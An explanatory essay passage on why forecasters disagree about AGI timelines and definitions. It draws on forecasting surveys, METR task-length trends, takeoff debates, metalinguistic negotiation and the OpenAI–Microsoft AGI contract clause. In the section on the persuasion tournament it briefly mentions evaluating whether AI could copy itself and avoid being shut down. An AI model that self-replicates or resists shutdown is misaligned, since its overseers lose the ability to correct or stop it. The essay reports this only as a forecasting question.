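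A panel can take into account things that nobody foresaw in 2020, and it won't refuse to call a system AGI because of one video game. But each judge applies a private standard. In LEAP's AGI question, AGI exists when most of a panel agrees that it does. The date therefore depends on when AI satisfies the panel's median member, and no forecaster knows in advance what that will take. Two panellists with the same expectations of AI could give dates ten years apart because one expects their colleagues to apply a stricter standard.

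Most real questions mix the two. Even in the narrow version, Metaculus's administrators have to judge whether a Turing test was well designed and whether a demonstration was "sufficiently similar" to the one described. Mixing can also make it unclear how a question should resolve. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question but also required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had been achieved. It was unclear how the question would resolve if the experts said yes but the video game remained unbeaten. One trader bet against it because of the game and the need for a unified system, while another wouldn't bet at all because they considered "industry experts" biased.

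Fixed wording removes the largest differences in what people are forecasting. For example, people asked about a model Ferrari won't answer about GDP. Smaller differences remain because some people go by the title and others by the fine print, and some treat the examples as a complete list while others treat them as a sample. These differences have little effect on a comparison between groups if each group has the same mix of readers. If a third of economists and a third of computer scientists read a scenario loosely, both medians shift in much the same way, and the gap between them still mostly reflects belief. The comparison fails if one profession reads more loosely than another, which might happen if people who use the newest models every day recognise a "future" ability as something the models can already do.

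Researchers could check for this by asking panellists which parts of a scenario today's AI already satisfies. Murphy said the institute had tested a version of the question with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys introduce other errors.

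## Why do people who expect the same near-term progress give different dates?

Two forecasters can mean the same thing by AGI, expect AI to do equally well on next year's tests, and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Some evidence comes from a survey in which AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their predictions with what happened.

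Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the newsletter or on X. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so as a group they expected it much sooner than the AI researchers who gave 2047. The respondents also forecast scores on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and some of AI's wider effects, including the revenue of three AI companies.

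| What they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

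Epoch AI then divided the respondents by their HLMI date. People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people with later dates averaged +0.059. Higher scores mean better forecasts, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups forecast equally well, chance would still produce a difference this large about 39% of the time.

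The groups were equally accurate, but people with early HLMI dates tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath. The overall median there was almost exactly right, so the early group may have overshot by about as much as the later group undershot. About four-fifths of the later group expected HLMI between 2031 and 2040, so we can't tell from the survey how well somebody who expects HLMI in 2080 predicts benchmarks.

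### From a test score to a job

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was about 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone with Erdil's timeline could expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland but think they are weaker evidence that AI is close to doing people's jobs.

There are good reasons to doubt that a high benchmark score means AI can do the job. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and goals that change halfway through. A system could therefore beat human experts on all seven RE-Bench problems and still do poorly on real research projects.

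This disagreement can be worth decades, but only in certain forms. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, METR's figure in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Suppose this figure also doubles every seven months, and that a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when it reaches some length H. The wait is then

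wait = 7 months × log₂(H / 3.1 hours).

A forecaster who thinks a month of work (160 hours) is enough arrives at a date 40 months away, in 2029. One who requires ten years of work (20,000 hours) arrives at a date 89 months away, in 2033. The second requirement is 125 times as long but moves the date by only four years.

So a forecaster who expects this trend to continue can't move the date from 2030 to 2060 just by requiring AI to complete longer tasks. To defend 2060, they have to argue either that the trend will slow down a lot or that tidy software tasks of *any* length leave out something essential to most jobs. Next year's scores will provide little evidence about either claim.

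The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The AI Digest survey gives this mixed support. Its respondents predicted benchmark results fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half, and revenue is one of the better signs that customers find the models useful.

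### Three factual disputes

Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter of their review to what they call cruxes, factual questions on which a person's timeline depends. They name three: whether current methods are enough, how fast AI will spread, and how fast gains in capability will compound.

The dispute over current methods is arguably the central one. People who think that more computing power and data will produce AGI point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular scale. Doubters reply that AI developers will use up the stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and that today's models don't properly understand cause and effect. Some add that such models can't invent the methods that would replace them, so progress will have to wait for people to do it.

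People who all expect excellent benchmark scores next year can still give AGI dates more than 20 years apart because of one disagreement alone, which is whether current methods are enough. Sarma and colleagues associate the belief that they are enough with dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, the belief that AI needs some targeted inventions with the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the belief that it needs an entirely new approach with the 2050s or later.

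The review's evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed and already rather old. Experienced programmers in one trial were 19% slower when they used AI tools from early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of the Danish labour market found hardly any effect from AI up to early 2024. Today's models are far stronger, and people who expect rapid adoption argue that a sufficiently capable AI would solve its own deployment problems.

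Slow adoption delays transformation, but it doesn't obviously delay the first system that meets a capability definition of AGI. It would delay that system too if AI has to learn from real-world use to become AGI.

The third dispute is about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research on AI. Some people expect years of progress to happen in months, perhaps inside one company before outsiders notice. Others expect a smoother acceleration over several years, with plenty of warning. Still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas could mean that superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI research is fully automated.

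Some of the disagreement here is about the meaning of "takeoff", the usual name for this period of rapid improvement. Nick Bostrom defines it by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If a laboratory got from human-level AI to superintelligence in two days but released nothing, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and might not yet have started by Christiano's.

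Takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, begins after human-level AI exists, so its speed affects the dates of later milestones such as superintelligence but not the date of human-level AI. But AI can also speed up research before it reaches human level, and people who expect a large early speed-up will give earlier dates for AGI too.

### "Some, but not all"

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. The 69-year gap between researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation strongly supports the view that definitions drive some of it, since those two definitions are nearly equivalent. As evidence that other factors also matter, Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

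That is plausible, but their summary cites nothing for it, and the chapter on cruxes doesn't establish it either. The chapter sets out opposing positions, often from writers who define their terms differently, and doesn't estimate how many years each crux accounts for. The best evidence in the review comes from LEAP, where experts gave very different probabilities when answering the same question about a Millennium Prize problem.

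Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review's text. The human authors directed the work, corrected the drafts and checked every reference, and they mention finding invented citations and overconfident claims. Checking references does little to catch errors in sentences that cite no source. The review's conclusion is probably right, but it is better to rely on studies in which people who disagree answered the same questions.

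### Opponents who looked for the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran one such study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

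Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither moved much towards the other's view. Their forecasts of catastrophe, the main subject, differed more than a hundredfold at the end.

The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics and the concerned participants nearly agreed on whether it would arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But they disagreed widely about when they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

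A group that expects powerful AI in 2035 and a group that expects it in 2080 could both give it about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The groups that agreed about 2100 may therefore have disagreed by decades about when powerful AI will arrive too, though by far less than 405 years.

Most of those four centuries must come from what the sceptics expected after powerful AI arrived. Some thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities before it could change the world so much. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The institute says it still can't fully explain why they expected such a long interval. The displacement question was also hard to interpret. One reader asked whether people simply following the advice of AI systems that served them well would count as displacement.

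The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap in the catastrophe forecasts. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities would close even less of it. This calculation was about risk and doesn't directly cover timelines, but it suggests that the two sides' main disagreement was not about the next few years.

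In July 2025, members of the teams that wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change the world gradually, attended a workshop together. Participants spent two days looking for a near-term prediction on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised not to find one. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams published in Asterisk that November, lists what they agreed on.

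They thought that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team barely agreed. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

The two sides had very different long-range forecasts. The *AI 2027* team's medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Strong AGI, as the two sides jointly defined it in the essay, would end that advantage, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't expect it before about 2075, at least 40 years after the *AI 2027* medians.

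According to the essay, both sides accept that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, and expects progress to speed up sharply once that research is automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory can't build strong AGI just by scaling up language models. They think AI will have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace, so slow adoption delays the capability itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which takes the *AI 2027* side, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that the need for real-world learning limits the pace.

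Some of the near-term agreement is weaker than it sounds, because much of it is about what is "possible" or wouldn't be surprising. Without each team's probabilities, we can't tell whether they expected the same things.

The agreement also didn't last. The teams had predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious if mathematics counts as science. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development. The teams' views of the 2030s differed so much that their near-term forecasts were always likely to diverge eventually, and a year of fast progress was enough to change one team's forecast.

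### When a forecast milestone arrives

Two of the Millennium Prize problems have now been solved with AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

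Hardly anyone expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026.

We can estimate how much the early solution favours the more bullish experts. If P is the chance of a solution within 15 years and the chance is the same every year, then

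chance in one year = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15).

An expert at the panel's upper quartile (81%) should have given a solution in the first year about a 10% chance, and one at the lower quartile (30%) about 2%. The early solution should have surprised both experts, but it was between four and five times as likely on the bullish expert's view. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the bullish expert about an 80% chance of having had the better model of AI and mathematics.

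LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems requires more than AI finding a proof. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by Reynolds, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI.

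LEAP also asked about 2027, and under these rules the answer will be no because the solution had to appear in print by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave 2%, so he will score almost perfectly, while a panellist who gave 50% because she correctly foresaw the breakthroughs of 2026 will score badly. Anyone who later uses these scores to decide whose view of AI to trust could pick the wrong person.

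The 2030 question is still open. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave it about 20%, while Mayland gave 40%. The award for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people solved before AI did, came seven years after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends the institute's unhurried process, which depends on people understanding a proof as well as on the proof being correct. A low forecast for 2030 could have come from doubts about AI or from a careful reading of the rules. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

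A human proof could further complicate the verdict on Riemann. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, LEAP's specialists might hesitate to say that nobody could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though Navier–Stokes could still settle the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, and these two requirements may account for some of that long wait.

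METR's task-length measure has simpler rules. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's three groups how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and when it would complete an eight-hour task at that reliability. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The last column of the table gives the doubling time that each group's two medians imply, assuming the eight-hour date falls mid-year.

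| Group | Task length at the end of 2026 | Date for eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Nearly 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

The groups' forecasts differed by half an hour for the end of 2026 and by nine years for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks. If a task length of 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, so experts and superforecasters seem to have assumed that the old trend would continue until then. The same trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. All three groups therefore expected a slowdown, and they disagreed mainly about how severe it would be.

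On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the whole year and just below the other two groups' forecasts. If the measure doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in about February 2027. That would mean all three groups expected too much of a slowdown, but it would still be unclear how many eight-hour software tasks an AI has to master before it can replace an architect.

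The proofs also leave room for disagreement. They are strong evidence against the idea that AI can't solve problems that have defeated the best human minds, and they make it harder to argue that only people will find the next big idea in AI research. But as Williams points out, an ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Lifland and Erdil could both have predicted the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether the model that produced it could plan a wedding.

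Track records don't yet show whose long-range views to prefer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had settled by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on the three benchmarks the institute checked.

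METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked people in advance how much a result would change their minds, in a pilot with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When participants were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' barely changed, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

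The groups also forecast extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. This gap didn't close even when the groups supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this, so some of them may have been imagining a much weaker AI.

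## Is the choice of definition itself a disagreement about substance?

Suppose two people stop using the word "AGI", as Chalmers recommends, and find that they expect the same systems in the same years. They may still care which of those systems gets called AGI, because other people will act on the label.

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) calls this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people who use a word differently are disputing how they ought to use it, usually without saying so. In one of the paper's examples, Oscar and Callie are making chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about what it tastes like, but they set the threshold for "spicy" at different points, so each is right by his or her own standard. Cooks tend to stop adding spice once everybody calls a dish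 spicy, so Callie has a practical reason to resist the word. She and Oscar have a real disagreement about whether they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili.

Some arguments about words are factual. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in your country, you might point to Richard Feynman across the room and say "Feynman is tall". Somebody who objects is making a claim about local usage, which the visitor could check. Oscar and Callie have no established threshold to check, so they have to agree on one.

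The choice of definition can have serious consequences. A 2002 US Justice Department document reserved "torture" for pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. An official who follows that definition can consistently deny that waterboarding is torture. As Plunkett and Sundell point out, people still have to decide which definition is better for moral and legal discussions about prisoners.

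"AGI" has a vague threshold, as "spicy" does, and it can also be a term of praise. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term became popular, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" because it implied that researchers with narrower aims weren't doing meaningful work.

Someone who claims that AGI has arrived may be applying a definition already given, rather than trying to change how people use the word. Before Jensen Huang made this claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. According to pontifexaaman, in *PONTIFEX*, Huang answered within that definition and soon added that many people use "it" for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". Someone who disagreed with him could have asked for an example of such a company.

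### What a choice of milestone can imply

Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a given capability often think the danger or opportunity begins as soon as such a system exists. On that view, governments have to prepare beforehand, because growth statistics will show the change too late. Forecasters who predict when AI will have transformative effects may think little changes until people use AI widely, so a laboratory's announcement is no reason to rewrite the tax code. If each group calls its own event "the arrival of AGI", it is also recommending when everyone else should start paying attention.

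But a forecast doesn't always show what the forecaster thinks is important. The researchers who gave dates for HLMI were answering a question that AI Impacts had written, and many economists forecast GDP because it is what they study. A milestone is better evidence of this when forecasters choose it themselves and defend the choice.

### Does any capability threshold matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor defend their choice in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, whatever definition the company used. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have "no clear capability threshold that has particular significance"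 and no immediate effect on the world.

Their main reason is that they expect adoption to take decades. In the meantime, workers also move to tasks that nobody has automated yet, so AI that outperforms people at most of today's valuable work might not cause sudden mass unemployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about geopolitics. They think a country's success depends more on how well it uses AI than on whether it builds AGI first, because rivals copy new capabilities quickly. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025.

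On safety, they distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. Its power depends on the access people give it. They object that Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two by listing both proving theorems and ordering materials. A company could build a system that proves theorems without letting it order anything. They therefore reject the idea that people must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability.

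Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than it describes any particular system. For example, AI can't outperform medical researchers at their whole job unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, which they say we shouldn't do. A laboratory can't test for AGI in this sense, so people could recognise it only afterwards.

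Much of this case depends on how long adoption takes. Knowing the date of a capability is little help in predicting when the economy will change if adoption takes decades, but it would help a great deal if adoption took two years. So a critic who objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of milestone may really be disputing their estimate of adoption time, which is a factual disagreement.

The best reply is that a system that could automate AI research wouldn't need customers. Its developer could run thousands of copies on its own computers, and they might produce a far stronger system before any hospital or law firm had adopted the first one. This is why the AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher as a separate milestone.

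Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt this possibility. Even if AI methods improve very quickly, they expect innovation and adoption to proceed at a human pace. They also think research has bottlenecks that automation may not remove, such as the cost of computing power, the need for real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. However, they admit they could be wrong and that self-improving AI might cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if adoption is slow. They recommend early warning systems for self-improvement.

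That concession weakens the claim that no capability threshold has special significance, since an early warning of something insignificant would be of little use. But Narayanan and Kapoor still have a good argument against using AGI as the threshold, which is that AGI could exist while AI was far from improving itself, or AI could be close to improving itself without AGI. Anyone worried about automated research should therefore forecast that directly instead of AGI.

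METR's November estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress gives the reply some support, but it doesn't show that progress suddenly accelerates at some point.

### A contract that depended on the definition

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, but there was at least one exception at the time. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could have lost a great deal from such a declaration.

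The programmer Simon Willison traces the history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's charter.

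That wording is vague, and for years OpenAI alone could decide whether a system qualified as AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial condition. According to Willison, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the earlier definition, so a system would have to meet both.

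Adding a condition to a definition of AGI can't make AGI arrive earlier, but it can make it arrive much later. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. A system could do most jobs better than people and still not qualify as AGI, because competitors might sell similar systems so cheaply that nobody made much profit. The $100 billion profit threshold was based on what investors were owed, not on a theory of intelligence. It presumably protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI's technology could repay its investment.

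The companies changed the process in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several rights and payments still depended on the result:

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
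| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027 instead of 2029, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $20 billion less. The companies could have agreed on everything the system could do and still had a very good reason to argue about whether it was AGI. (Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have shared in some of OpenAI's gain.)

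The panel would have faced both kinds of argument about words. It would have had to apply the contract's existing definition, much as the visitor asks what people already mean by "tall". Where the contract was vague, it would have had to choose a threshold, as Oscar and Callie did, with billions of dollars depending on the choice.

In April 2026 the companies made the question irrelevant to the payments, which Microsoft (2026) announced would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The agreement also let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider. Alex Heath argues in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that access to more computing power was clearly worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant". Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI had arrived therefore did not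 change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### When the word doesn't matter

The two companies removed an expensive potential dispute by using calendar dates, without agreeing on what AGI is. This supports the view that people should stop arguing about the definition and name the milestone they mean. Altman himself has called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*.

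Many disputes about whether to call a system AGI are idle. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale on which ChatGPT counted as "emerging AGI", because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Someone who refuses to call ChatGPT any kind of AGI could still agree that it had those abilities. Plunkett and Sundell also say that it may not matter much which states people include in the Midwest, but that it can matter a great deal whether people call American drug policy a "war".

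The philosopher Teresa Marques goes further in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The example of AGI gives some support to both parts of her claim. Two people can disagree about whether a government should restrict a powerful model without using the word "AGI", and they might still disagree if they agreed to call the model AGI.

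Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this, because they distinguish the subject of an argument from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to choose a car to buy. Likewise, people may argue about the meaning of AGI because they disagree about what governments or companies should do. If so, they would usually do better to discuss that question directly.

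People who disagree about what AGI means can't always avoid the word. If a law refers to AGI, its definition can affect which systems the law covers and who is responsible for what they do, as Pei Wang told Scientific American. OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the term because both were willing to sign a new agreement, but a company that had to obey such a law couldn't change the law's wording on its own.

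### If they agreed on every date

One way to tell whether a definitional dispute matters is to ask whether the parties would still favor different actions if they agreed on the date of every milestone. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect automated AI research in 2028, AI that outperforms most professionals in 2035, and 10% economic growth in 2050. Ana calls the first milestone AGI, and Ben uses the term for the last. If they both want governments to inspect AI laboratories before 2028 and expand retraining in the 2040s, their dispute about the word makes no practical difference.

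But Ana might want inspections to begin immediately, while Ben would wait until most firms use AI. They would then disagree about substance, and a survey of timelines wouldn't show it. They may differ about values, such as how much to give up to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. They may also differ about facts other than dates, such as whether inspectors could recognise a dangerous system.

It helps to ask what both people would want the *same* government or company to do, because organizations with different jobs, such as a pension fund and an intelligence agency, will act differently even if they agree about everything. The parties may also have opposing interests. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on every date and still wanted different verdicts from the panel, so their definition mattered even if they didn't disagree about AI.

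Narayanan and Kapoor can't yet apply this test to their dispute with the *AI 2027* team, because the two sides' dates for strong AGI are decades apart. But if Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated research to produce superintelligence within a year, they would probably pay much more attention to the laboratories, since they already want early warning of self-improvement. If the *AI 2027* team expected 50 years of gradual adoption, with no sudden acceleration in research, it would have much less reason to treat the first superhuman researcher as a turning point.
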